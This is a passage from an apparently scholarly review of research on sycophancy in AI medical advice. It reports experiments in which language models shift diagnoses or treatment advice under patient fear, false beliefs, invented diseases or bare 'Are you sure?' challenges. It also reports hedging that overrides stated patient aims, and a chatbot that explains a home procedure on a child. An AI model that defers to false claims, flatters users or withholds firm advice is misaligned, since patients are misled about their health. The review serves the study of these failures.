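| Gemini | Patient, neutral | 42 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini | Patient fears treatment | 42 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
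| Gemini | Patient fears no treatment | 41 | 17 | 3 | 6 |

No model hedged when a clinician described the case. When the patient described it without expressing any emotion, Claude and Gemini each hedged on four cases. ChatGPT almost never hedged in any version.

The change of voice also affected which treatment the models recommended. Among cases where the model recommended treatment both times, Gemini switched from clipping to coiling in six and ChatGPT in seven, and neither switched from coiling to clipping. Gemini also withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases and never added one.

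These shifts are hard to justify, because the neutral account contains the same clinical facts and no new wishes. An assumption that patients prefer to avoid open surgery might be reasonable, but the answer should then state it or include a question about it. Overall, the shifts didn't make the advice worse. Across the three models, 20 of the 38 shifts moved the answer to the specialists' choice.

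When a model gave a definite recommendation in both versions, it chose the same option in 78% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the comparison. In all four versions, ChatGPT recommended treatment significantly more often than the specialists did.

Emotion also changed the tone of some answers more than their substance. Gemini opened with empathy in 85% of its answers to prompts expressing fear of leaving the aneurysm untreated, and in 40% of its answers to prompts expressing fear of treatment. It also used slightly more confident language in the first case. Narayan and colleagues worry that the combination of empathy and confidence makes patients more likely to accept the advice. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because no patients took part.

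### Whether fear of surgery is a reason

Adding either kind of anxiety to the neutral account moved the models' answers towards the specialists' decision 10 times and away from it 18 times. Narayan and colleagues treat this as evidence of sycophancy. They argue that the anxiety doesn't change the aneurysm and that the specialists' decision is the best available standard, so when an assistant moves away from that decision, the patient's emotions have made its judgement worse.

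The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fair coin tossed 28 times would give a split at least as uneven nearly one time in five. Random changes would also tend to move the models away from the specialists, because the two already agreed on whether to treat in about three-quarters of the neutral cases, and any change in those cases would create a disagreement.

The scoring adds to the problem because Narayan and colleagues counted a shift as towards the specialists only if the new answer matched the specialists' exact choice, and counted every other shift as away. If the specialists wanted to leave the aneurysm alone, a model that moved from clipping to coiling would count as moving away, though neither answer matched theirs.

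Taking the most common of five answers reduces noise in clear cases but not in close ones. If a model recommends treatment in 60% of its answers and monitoring in the rest, two batches of five will give different majorities 43% of the time.

A more basic objection is that the specialists made their decisions for the real patients, without the statements that the researchers added. Someone who dreads brain surgery may reasonably prefer to live with a small chance of rupture, and a good specialist who heard this might change the plan. If fear of treatment should count in the decision, the specialists' original choice is no longer the right standard for that version of the case.

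But most of the shifts don't look like responses to the patient's wishes either. A patient's fear of treatment should lead to more advice against treating, whether the cause is appropriate weight on the patient's values or sycophancy. Across the three models, five recommendations changed from treating to not treating when the patient feared treatment, and seven changed the other way. Gemini recommended coiling for 21 patients who feared treatment, up from 16 in the neutral version. Among definite answers, the clearest shift in the expected direction came from ChatGPT, which switched to recommending treatment for three patients who feared going without it.

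When the patient expressed fear of treatment, Claude moved from recommending it to hedging in 10 of the 24 cases where it had recommended it, and never moved from hedging to recommending it. A result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. None of Claude's recommendations against treatment became hedges, so the patient's statement had an effect only where it conflicted with Claude's advice.

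Narayan and colleagues call this "algorithmic risk aversion" and link it to Anthropic's method of training Claude on written principles. The three models differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't identify the cause. The "hedge" category also doesn't show whether the advice got worse, because it includes both answers that merely send her back to her doctor and answers that say the choice now depends on how she weighs the operation against a possible bleed. Under the rule for judging a changed recommendation, Claude could properly give the second kind of answer, but it shouldn't switch to monitoring because of an ambiguous fear.

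The easiest next step would be to read Claude's answers in those ten cases and record whether each one explains what the decision depends on or asks the patient about it. New versions of the patient's account could then show whether Claude was responding to her values or her distress.

| Added to the neutral account | If the model responds to values | If it responds to distress |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm terrified of the procedure, but I want whatever gives me the longest life" | Keeps recommending treatment where it lengthens life | Hedges or backs away |
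| "I've thought about it calmly, and I'd rather risk a bleed than have an operation" | Moves towards monitoring | Changes little |
| "I'm terrified of losing my job" | Changes nothing | Hedges or backs away |

The researchers should also ask the model to estimate the risks of rupture and treatment in every version. If its estimate of the risk of surgery rises when the patient says she is frightened, the model has made an error, even if monitoring turns out to suit her.

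The specialists could also provide a fairer standard if one team judged the cases with the patient's statement and a different team judged them without it. If specialists who read about her fear of treatment also moved towards monitoring or offered her a conditional choice, Claude's hedges would look more like responsiveness. If they still recommended treatment but spent longer reassuring her, the charge of sycophancy would be stronger.

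## Model experiments with mistaken beliefs and stated values

The aneurysm experiment couldn't show whether a patient's fear of surgery came from her values or from a mistake about the risk. Other researchers avoid this problem by having the patient state a belief or a value explicitly. The advice shouldn't change if she wrongly believes that she has a certain disease, but it usually should if she says she would trade some length of life for fewer side effects.

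### Patients who name the wrong disease

Earlier studies found that models accept false medical claims. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied illogical requests about drugs. In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues (2025) presented false claims to models either with a medical question or after the model had answered it. In such tests, the user usually made only one false claim per case, so the results couldn't show whether a model resists implausible claims better than plausible ones.

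In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) varied what a simulated patient claimed about the diagnosis. They rewrote 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and case reports as patients' own accounts. The model under test read the symptoms and listed its five most likely diagnoses. A second model played the patient and sent three messages insisting on a belief, with instructions not to add symptoms or test results. The patient named the correct diagnosis, a close alternative, an unrelated disease, an unrelated organ or an invented disease.

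In one conversation, a 60-year-old man who had spent 20 years in glass manufacturing described breathlessness and a chest X-ray typical of silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, ranked silicosis first in its list of possible diagnoses, with full confidence. The patient replied that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether he might have "Vorliera syndrome", which doesn't exist. After that one message, Gemma moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of the list and kept it there.

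Across the nine models, the patient's false belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models in the two most popular chat assistants at the time, adopted a close alternative in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations.

Eight of the nine models adopted close alternatives more often than less plausible diseases. But four of the seven open models adopted an invented disease more often than a real, unrelated one, perhaps because no known facts contradict an invented disease. Gemma adopted invented diseases in 50.0% of conversations, and MedGemma, a version with extra medical training, did so in 26.2%. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

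How the patient argued also mattered. Models adopted the belief in 12.6% to 21.9% of conversations, on average, when the patient cited online reading, dreaded the model's diagnosis or quoted other AI systems. The figure rose to 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept missing. This patient also said he had been ill for a long time and doctors always gave him the common diagnosis. A clinician would treat that as medical history, which could justify a closer look at less common diseases but not accepting an invented one.

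### When the patient only expresses doubt

Manoranjan and colleagues also included two patients who named no disease. One asked only practical questions, and the other said that something didn't feel right and asked whether the model was sure. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis had changed after three messages in these conversations and in those where the patient proposed a close alternative.

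| Model | Practical questions | Doubt alone | Close alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2% | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5% | 78.6% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 76.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 63.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 48.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5% | 42.9% | 33.9% |
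| MedGemma-27B | 4.7% | 40.5% | 48.3% |

Doubt alone changed the diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. For every model except MedGemma, it did so more often than a rival diagnosis did. A likely reason is that the model can check a named disease against the symptoms and reject it, while a patient who asks "Are you sure?" gives it only its own answer to examine.

The models had some reason to reconsider. On the exam cases, the first diagnosis was correct only 60.3% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 43.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But being unsure of a diagnosis doesn't mean that another one is more likely. Suppose a model gives silicosis a 50% chance and the next disease on its list 25%. If patients express doubt $r$ times as often when silicosis is wrong as when it is right, the odds between the two diseases become

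$$\frac{0.50}{0.25 \times r} = \frac{2}{r}.$$

The second disease ranks above silicosis only if $r$ is greater than 2. Few patients can tell silicosis from other kinds of lung scarring by instinct, so $r$ should be close to 1. The model could reasonably admit uncertainty or suggest a test, but it should still rank silicosis first.

Overall, models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of the conversations where the patient named a false belief, and in nearly half of those cases they moved to a disease the patient hadn't mentioned. Moving to an unmentioned disease loosely fits the definition of sycophancy, because the patient seems to want a different answer and the model supplies one without new evidence, though not one she suggested. "Changed its diagnosis under pressure" therefore covers more than agreement with false beliefs.

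Even the 32.1% for close alternatives may include some changes that the patient's belief didn't cause. A close alternative is often the model's second choice, so the model may switch to it simply because it abandoned its first. A fairer measure would subtract how often the model switches to the same disease when it is only given reason to doubt its first choice. Invented diseases such as Vorliera syndrome don't have this problem, because the model wouldn't arrive at them just by reconsidering.

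Another result suggests that the objection itself causes much of the change in diagnosis. When Claude Sonnet 5's first diagnosis in an exam case was correct and the patient named the same disease, the model kept it in 75.0% of conversations, slightly less often than when the patient named a close alternative (79.4%). This probably happened because some of the scripted patients objected to whatever the model had put first, even when it matched their own belief.

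A model that resists false beliefs may also resist true ones. Claude Sonnet 5's first diagnosis was wrong in about 40% of the exam cases. When the patient named the correct disease, it corrected its diagnosis in about one in six of the conversations it had started wrongly, or 6.7% of all conversations. Llama-3.1-8B did so in nearly three-quarters of the conversations it had started wrongly, but it adopted close alternatives almost as readily as correct diagnoses. It therefore seems to have followed the patient largely regardless of whether the patient was right.

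The experiment measures diagnoses rather than recommendations, and a changed diagnosis may not change the recommendation. For example, two lung diseases may call for the same scan. The researchers also turned off the models' optional reasoning modes, so the results may not hold for an assistant that works through the symptoms before it replies.

### Challenges to a correct answer

Ping and colleagues avoided much of the uncertainty about wrong first answers by using questions that models usually get right. They drew 500 questions with verified answers from US government health websites and paired each with a false claim that a physician had checked. In half of the trials, the user made the false claim in the opening question. In the other half, the user asked neutrally and then challenged the answer. The researchers counted these trials only if the first answer was correct.

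The researchers also varied the user's claimed profession, the evidence the user cited, and whether the model's instructions included the verified answer. They ran every combination ten times on each of five open models, for a total of 1.2 million trials. The models accepted the false claim in 6.99% of trials when the user made it after the model had answered, and in 2.53% when the user included it with the question.

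| What the user claimed | Gave in, claim with the question | Gave in, claim after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| To have read it online | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| To be a nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| To be a medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| To be a physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |
| No supporting source | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert agreement | 3.08% | 5.67% |

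The first four rows average over the evidence cited, and the last three over the professions.

The overall difference between the two columns is less certain than 1.2 million trials might suggest, because the two columns were scored differently. When the claim came with the question, a reply counted as giving in only if it was wrong and matched the claim. When the claim came later, a reply also counted if it substantially retreated from the correct answer. Ping and colleagues report that SycEval found the reverse, with models giving in more often when the false claim came with the question. SycEval used the same collection of health questions but tested three closed models, so the effect of timing may depend on the model or the scoring.

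After adjusting for the question and the model, the odds that an assistant gave in to a challenge were 2.62 times as high when it came from a physician as when it came from someone who had read the claim online. A physician's opinion is evidence about a medical question, even if the assistant can't check who is typing. But medical students had more influence than nurses, so the pattern doesn't follow expertise. The wording may explain this, because the student had learned the claim in "medical coursework", which suggests a textbook, while the nurse had found it in "clinical experience".

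Deference to experts can't justify every case, because models still gave in to 6.30% of challenges when their instructions included the verified answer. In earlier experiments, the patients who influenced doctors' prescribing knew something about their own symptoms that the doctors didn't, whereas here the user made a false claim.

Invented evidence made models more likely to give in when it came with the question, but less likely when it came as a challenge after the model had answered. Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two of the models. When the user cited invented sources, these models used 24.1% of their sentences to assess the user's claims after a challenge, compared with 18.2% when the sources came with the question. Perhaps a model can examine the citation once it has answered, but uses it as material while still working out its answer.

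A simpler explanation may be the wording, which changed along with the evidence. The challenge without a source ended by asking whether the model was sure about its previous answer, while the challenges with sources asked it to reconsider. "Are you sure?" may be unusually effective at getting models to change their answers, as it was in the diagnosis experiment. The reasoning records fit this explanation. After a challenge, models gave in less than 2% of the time when they wrote little about their earlier answer, and about 77% of the time when sentences about it made up more than 40% of the reasoning. But a model that is about to retract an answer will naturally discuss it, so the self-examination may result from the decision to retract rather than cause it.

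The reversal also didn't hold for every model. With one invented article, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B gave in to a challenge rose from 7.91% to 12.55%.

How often models gave in varied more between questions than between models, partly because of the questions' topics. Models gave in on 16.6% of trials about how common a disease is or who is at risk, but on 3.3% of trials about treatment. The treatment figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to take a drug, though a false belief about risk can also affect that decision.

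These rates are far below the 23.2% in the diagnosis experiment. Ping and colleagues' models answered factual questions, which they got right 90% of the time before any challenge, and the user challenged them only once. Manoranjan and colleagues' models chose among similar diseases and then faced three objections. Models seem less likely to abandon facts they reliably get right than judgements they have just made, which is a concern for medical advice because so much of it is judgement.

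### The priorities a model starts with

A patient's beliefs can be wrong, but there is no correct answer to how much she should care about living longer. A model's default recommendations favour some aims over others even before she states her values.

Telling a model whose view to take can change its recommendation. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) described a 14-year-old boy who was shorter than most boys his age but had no known disease. Growth hormone would require two years of daily injections and might add 2 cm to his height, or nothing. They gave GPT-4 the case three times, telling it to take the view of the treating physician, the insurer or the boy's parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to act as a hormone specialist and gave a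 scientific rationale for refusing it when told to act as an insurance representative.

Yu and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable because a patient can use it to bring in her own values. It also raises the question of whose values shape the recommendation, since a company that builds an assistant on such a model could write the insurer's perspective into instructions that patients never see. The model's estimate of how much the boy will grow should stay the same whichever perspective it is given. Yu and colleagues recommend decision analysis, a method from the 1950s that estimates the chance of each outcome separately from its value to the patient.

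*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the priorities of 12 models with those of 25 American physicians. Both groups chose between two medically reasonable options in each of the same 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. The models answered in the role of an experienced physician advising a patient.

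The researchers labelled each option by whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or leaves alone (0) four values: autonomy, which means respecting the patient's wishes, as well as the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice. If $\Delta_v$ is the first option's label for value $v$ minus the second option's, and $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v.$$

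The fitted weights $w_v$ show how strongly each value sways the choice, and the researchers converted them into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy had a share of 43.7% among the physicians, but only 6.1% to 12.8% in GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models fell within the range of individual physicians. If the other three values had equal weights, these shares would imply different choices in a case where one option follows the patient's wishes at the expense of one other value and the alternative does the opposite. The physicians would follow the patient's wishes about 61% of the time, and the four models 30% to 39%. Every case states what the patient or her representative wants, so the four models had this information when they recommended against those wishes.

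The ranking of values is less reliable than the comparison with physicians. When other physicians relabelled the options, mostly the same models were closest to and furthest from the panel, but only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values. The panel was also small and came mainly from academic medical centres.

The models' recommendations varied much less than the doctors'. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option, yet a typical model gave the same recommendation nearly every time. A patient who disagrees with her doctor's priorities can find another doctor with different ones, but everyone who consults the same assistant about such a case will tend to get the same answer, unless what they say about their values changes it.

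### Whether a stated value moves the advice

Basu tested this with four models and two cases: a cancer patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care doctor, and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model saw each case with twelve different value statements and once as a control, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive that recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

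All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu concludes that a model can say it has considered a patient's values without changing its advice much. The paper reports these shifts as 13% to 27% of the possible range in one place and 3% to 7% in another. The larger figures are correct because the scale spans four points, and the smaller ones seem to come from dividing by four twice.

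The acknowledgements are weak evidence because the models had instructions to integrate any stated preferences and then report, true or false, whether they had acknowledged them. The average shift, however, understates how far the models moved because it includes statements about wanting more options or a simpler plan, which Basu didn't expect to affect aggressiveness. Without those statements, the average is roughly 0.7 to 1.2 points.

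The starting ratings matter even more, because a model that begins at 2 can fall by only one point, and so no stated value could move it across the whole scale. Adding the reported shifts to the starting ratings gives the final ratings.

| What the patient wants | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stated | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Quality of life over length | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
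| The safest option | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The longest life, despite side effects | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A chance of a better outcome, despite higher risk | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For the patient who wanted the longest life, GPT-5.2's recommendation moved only half a point and Claude's moved two, but they finished in the same place because GPT-5.2's had started closer. The gap between the recommendations for that patient and for the one who put quality of life first was 1.5 points for GPT-5.2, 2.0 for Gemini, 2.5 for Claude and 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1. The models look fairly responsive to these two values, and the starting point matters most for patients who don't state any.

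Other values had less effect. When a patient asked for a cost-effective option, the rating changed by half a point with two of the models and not at all with the other two. The models may have given the request too little weight, or their original advice may already have been inexpensive.

This evidence is very limited. Most entries in the table average two answers, one per case, and a few rest on a single answer because the other was unreadable. The models scored their own advice, and no clinician checked whether a move from 2 to 4 meant a different treatment or just a bolder description of the same one. The chest case is also a poor test of whether values influence advice. Until someone has ruled out a heart attack, a patient's preference for gentle or natural treatment shouldn't keep her from urgent tests, so a model that became more conservative could have been making a mistake.

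One of Basu's attempted remedies provided an unplanned measure of noise. A second prompt criticised GPT-5.2's recommendation, but the criticism wasn't used to revise the answer, so GPT-5.2 in effect rated the same 13 versions of the chest case again. Two of the 13 ratings changed. The other five remedies, which included making the model fill in a decision table or describe its own leanings, changed between two and five ratings. None of these results was statistically significant.

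### Beliefs and values in the same patient

Taken at face value, the belief experiments show that models' recommendations shift too much in response to patients' mistaken beliefs, and Basu's experiment shows that they shift too little in response to patients' stated values. A model with both faults would reverse the roles in shared decision making by deferring to patients on medical facts and overlooking what matters to them. For example, the woman with lung cancer could get it to recommend radiation by repeating the myth that air spreads tumours, but not by mentioning her daughter's wedding.

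Such a model would be hard to correct because training it to resist users might make it give even less weight to the wedding, and training it to accommodate them might make it accept more myths.

The two faults could arise together because a false belief often contains an answer the model can copy. "I have Vorliera syndrome" includes a diagnosis the model can put at the top of its list, whereas the model has to compare a wish to attend a wedding with survival at six months before the wish favours any treatment. A researcher could check this by having some patients ask for radiation without giving a reason. If that request changed the advice more than the wish to attend the wedding did, the model would be following the answer it was given.

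So far, though, nobody has shown that any one model has both faults. Manoranjan and colleagues, Ping and colleagues, and Basu tested different models. The closest overlap is between two related models, and it is some evidence against the faults occurring together. A Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 gave in to false challenges more often than any other model in Ping and colleagues' experiment (14.1%), and the version of DeepSeek-R1 that Basu tested was the most responsive to patients' values. If this is more than coincidence, some models may be easier to sway, whether or not the user has given them a good reason.

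Experiments on mistaken beliefs and experiments on stated values have remained separate because they use different kinds of cases. To show that a model has accepted a falsehood, researchers pick questions with one verified answer, which Ping and colleagues note rules out clinical decisions. To show that a stated value affects the model's answer, they pick decisions with more than one reasonable answer.

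Chandak and colleagues came closest to testing both whether decisions stay the same when only the wording changes and whether they change as they should when the patient's values change. They rewrote the sentences about values in their dilemmas and gave the new versions to three models. Rewording those sentences without changing their meaning reversed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the original was repeated. Reversing the values reversed 23%. So the models responded much more to what the patient wanted than to the wording. It is unclear whether 23% is enough, since other considerations may rightly outweigh the patient's wishes, and the physicians didn't judge the reversed versions. None of the versions tested a false medical belief.

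A decision with no single right answer can still involve settled facts. Doctors may disagree about whether a particular patient should have surgery or radiation, but they agree that air doesn't spread the tumour. A researcher could therefore give a model the lung cancer case with the myth, with the wedding, with only "Are you sure?" added, and with none of these, running each version many times. The most informative version would have the patient repeat the myth and also say that she wants to live as long as possible. Because the myth favours radiation and her aim favours surgery, the recommendation would show which one the model had followed.

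## Tests of a product on the market and records of real conversations

The experiments described so far tested language models on invented patients. The public uses finished products, which can add their own instructions and safeguards to a model. OpenAI launched one such product for health questions, ChatGPT Health, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether its advice on how urgently to seek care was safe and whether irrelevant details could change it (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

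### Remarks by friends and relatives

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two forms. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as test results. For each of these 60 cases, ChatGPT Health had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had already judged the cases, accepting only one level of urgency in 30 clear cases and either of two neighbouring levels in 30 borderline cases.

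Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether they faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether the message included someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". With one answer per version, there were 960 answers in total.

In the borderline cases, the advice differed from the assistant's baseline answer in 32 of 240 answers with such a remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). Race, sex and obstacles had no significant effect, though the estimates for race and sex were too imprecise to rule out differences that matter.

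It is harder to tell whether the assistant followed the remarks. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention only friends and relatives who played down the symptoms in their summary, but according to their methods section the remarks contained either false reassurance or false alarm. They also report that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40. Eight of the 40 shifts happened without any remark, so between 13 and 21 of the other 32 were towards less urgent care. If the shifts towards more urgent care followed false alarms, the assistant may have deferred to the friend or relative in nearly every shift that followed a remark. If they followed reassurance, the remarks merely made its advice less stable. The researchers have published all the prompts and answers, so anyone could match each shift to its remark.

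Few of the shifts were dangerous. Of the 32 shifts after a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and only 3 of the 480 borderline answers recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe. A friend who has seen the patient also provides a little evidence, which could reasonably tip a close decision, but the assistant would do better to ask what the friend noticed.

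### What an odds ratio of 11.7 means

Shifts were four times as common with a remark as without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues summarise this effect as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which readers could easily misread as meaning that a remark made a shift about twelve times as likely.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between odds and probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With a remark, the odds of a shift were 32 to 208, and without one they were 8 to 232, so the ratio is

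$$\frac{32/208}{8/232} \approx 4.5.$$

The rest comes from the statistical model, which estimates the effect within a single case and allows some cases to shift more easily than others. Suppose that 18.5% of the borderline cases can shift and the others never do. If the chance of a shift in the first group rises from 18% to 72%, the figures are as follows.

| Cases | Shifts without a remark | Shifts with a remark | Ratio of chances | Ratio of odds |
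|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that can shift | 18% | 72% | 4 | 11.7 |
| All borderline cases | 3.3% | 13.3% | 4 | 4.5 |

The real model assumes a continuous spread of cases instead of two groups, but the principle is the same. An odds ratio of 11.7 can be correct for a case that is easy to shift even though the overall rate only quadruples. The confidence interval is wide because there were few shifts.

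### Why the clear cases seemed unaffected

The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a friend's opinion has little influence when the clinical signs are strong, but can matter more when the case is borderline. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that models rarely change their answers when challenged on facts they reliably get right.

But the two results measure different things. For borderline cases the researchers counted any change in the recommendation, while for clear cases they counted only recommendations that were not urgent enough. Eight of the 30 clear cases needed only care at home, the lowest level, so no remark could have produced that error. In the two versions of an asthma emergency, the assistant recommended too little urgency in 28 of 32 answers, which left almost no room for a reassuring remark to add errors. Recommendations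 may well be more stable in clear cases, but a fair comparison would count every change in both groups.

The result that drew the most attention was that ChatGPT Health underestimated the emergency in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). Those asthma answers account for most of the 33. All 64 answers came from two scenarios, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a later test of strokes and three other textbook emergencies, the assistant sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers.

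When a 27-year-old patient described suicidal thoughts, the product showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 answers to the version without test results and in none of the 16 to the version with normal blood tests. The recommended urgency was the same throughout. Normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line, but they may not have caused the difference. Across seven such scenarios, each in two forms, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 forms, and the researchers found no consistent link with test results or severity.

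### Criticism of the test

In the *Peer Review File* published by the journal, one reviewer objected that most of the variations hardly affected the answers, so the assistant hadn't really faced 960 separate tests. This matters for the remarks too, because the 480 borderline answers came from only 15 scenarios, and a few unusually changeable scenarios could account for many of the 32 shifts.

The same reviewer thought that no patient would write prompts like these, and suggested letting the assistant answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the four-way choice because it made the answers easy to code, but listed it as a limitation. They argued that real messages are messier than their test cases, so the product would probably do no better in practice.

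*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a partial replication, criticises this format in more detail. The prompt required the assistant to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message, and make a choice even if it would normally ask a question first. In openly available models, internal features linked to medical content were active while the models read a case but inactive when they chose a letter. This suggests that the letter may be a poor guide to what a model would write in a full answer.

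The paper is about missed emergencies, but the forced choice could also have exaggerated or hidden the effect of the remarks. The ban on questions prevented the assistant from asking what the friend had seen.

OpenAI responded similarly. According to Pulse, a British publication for doctors, a spokesperson welcomed independent research but said that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company continuously updates the model. The January test used a version built on GPT-5-mini, so its results may not apply to later versions. Researchers can check the claim about typical use against records of what users write in real conversations.

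### What people write to chatbots

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, extracted about 11,000 health conversations, containing 25,000 user messages, from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The messages averaged 24 tokens (fewer than 20 words), and 55% of the conversations were a single question and answer. Users also tended to leave out important details. One asked how to lower a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic. These findings support OpenAI's point that users don't normally supply a clinician's orderly summary.

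The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to look for leading questions in messages that asked for a treatment recommendation. A leading question might ask whether a particular drug will work for the user's condition rather than which drug would be best. The model flagged leading questions in about 23% of these messages and in about 33% of the conversations that included at least one request for a treatment recommendation.

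A person who checked 100 labels agreed with 88 of them. If that sample had the same mix as the whole set, the true share could be from 11% to 35%, depending on how many of the 12 errors were false alarms and how many were omissions.

The definition is also broad enough to include "Will this drug work for my condition?", which names a treatment but doesn't reveal which answer the user wants. That question is close to the plain positive wording that Yun and colleagues compared with a negative version, and much milder than "Surgery is the better option, isn't it?" The 23% therefore measures how often people suggest a treatment, which is probably more often than they press for one.

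Suggesting a treatment does no harm if the treatment is suitable. Two clinicians judged 75 of the leading questions. One considered the suggested treatment inappropriate in 26 and the other in 28, but they agreed that it was inappropriate in only 18 (24% of the 75). Many of the examples involved doses of supplements or herbs that aren't accepted treatments. In one conversation, a parent wanted to perform a procedure on a child at home. The chatbot correctly answered that only professionals should do it, but then explained how to do it.

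Other triggers from the experiments seem less common. Only 1.99% of the conversations contained disagreement or negative emotion towards the chatbot's answers, so patients who object three times in a row may be unusual. Most users who dislike an answer may leave the conversation without objecting.

The sample includes only English conversations and leaves out any that the source collections had labelled toxic. Users who know that their messages will enter a public collection probably hold back, perhaps most about frightening or embarrassing illnesses. Some apparent patients may be students or researchers, and some users pretend to be clinicians to get round a chatbot's restrictions. Paruchuri and colleagues mainly analysed what users wrote, because many of the chatbots' answers came from outdated models. Their records show that leading questions are common, but not how often these questions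 change the advice.

### Whether agreeable advice changes decisions

Even if an assistant leans towards the user's view, the user may not follow its advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decisions, mostly economic ones such as how much to invest or give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

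The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. But conversations with it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but didn't leave people further apart than those who decided alone.

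Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the chatbot's facts and partly discount its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. People who used AI less than once a week moved less from their original leaning, perhaps because they are less aware that chatbots flatter.

The participants made no medical decisions about themselves. In the closest task, they considered how much society should pay to cure 100 people of a disease. They also had a full description of each task and had answered questions to show they understood it. A patient may instead rely on the assistant for the basic facts, and allowing for flattery won't correct those facts if they are wrong.

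Making people's choices more alike isn't always good, either. Two women with the same lung tumour might lean towards different treatments. An assistant that moves both towards the same one helps if one woman has misunderstood the survival figures, but does harm if each is following her own values.

### What users reward

Whether people like being agreed with matters to developers who train on users' ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no instructions, an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy above agreement, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

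| Version | Correct answers kept or given under pressure | Average satisfaction (out of 5) | Average trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |

The first column comes from a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. By the end, only 8.7% of the strongly sycophantic version's answers were correct. Participants rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without special instructions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results suggest that a developer gains little approval by making current assistants more agreeable, but may lose some by making them less agreeable.

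The objective version may also have seemed colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. This matters in medicine because an assistant could kindly reject the myth that air spreads tumours. Their experiments involved policy debates and, in a second study, feedback on emails, and none of the participants were ill. A patient deciding on an operation might value accuracy more than they did, or might want reassurance even more.

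### Stored profiles

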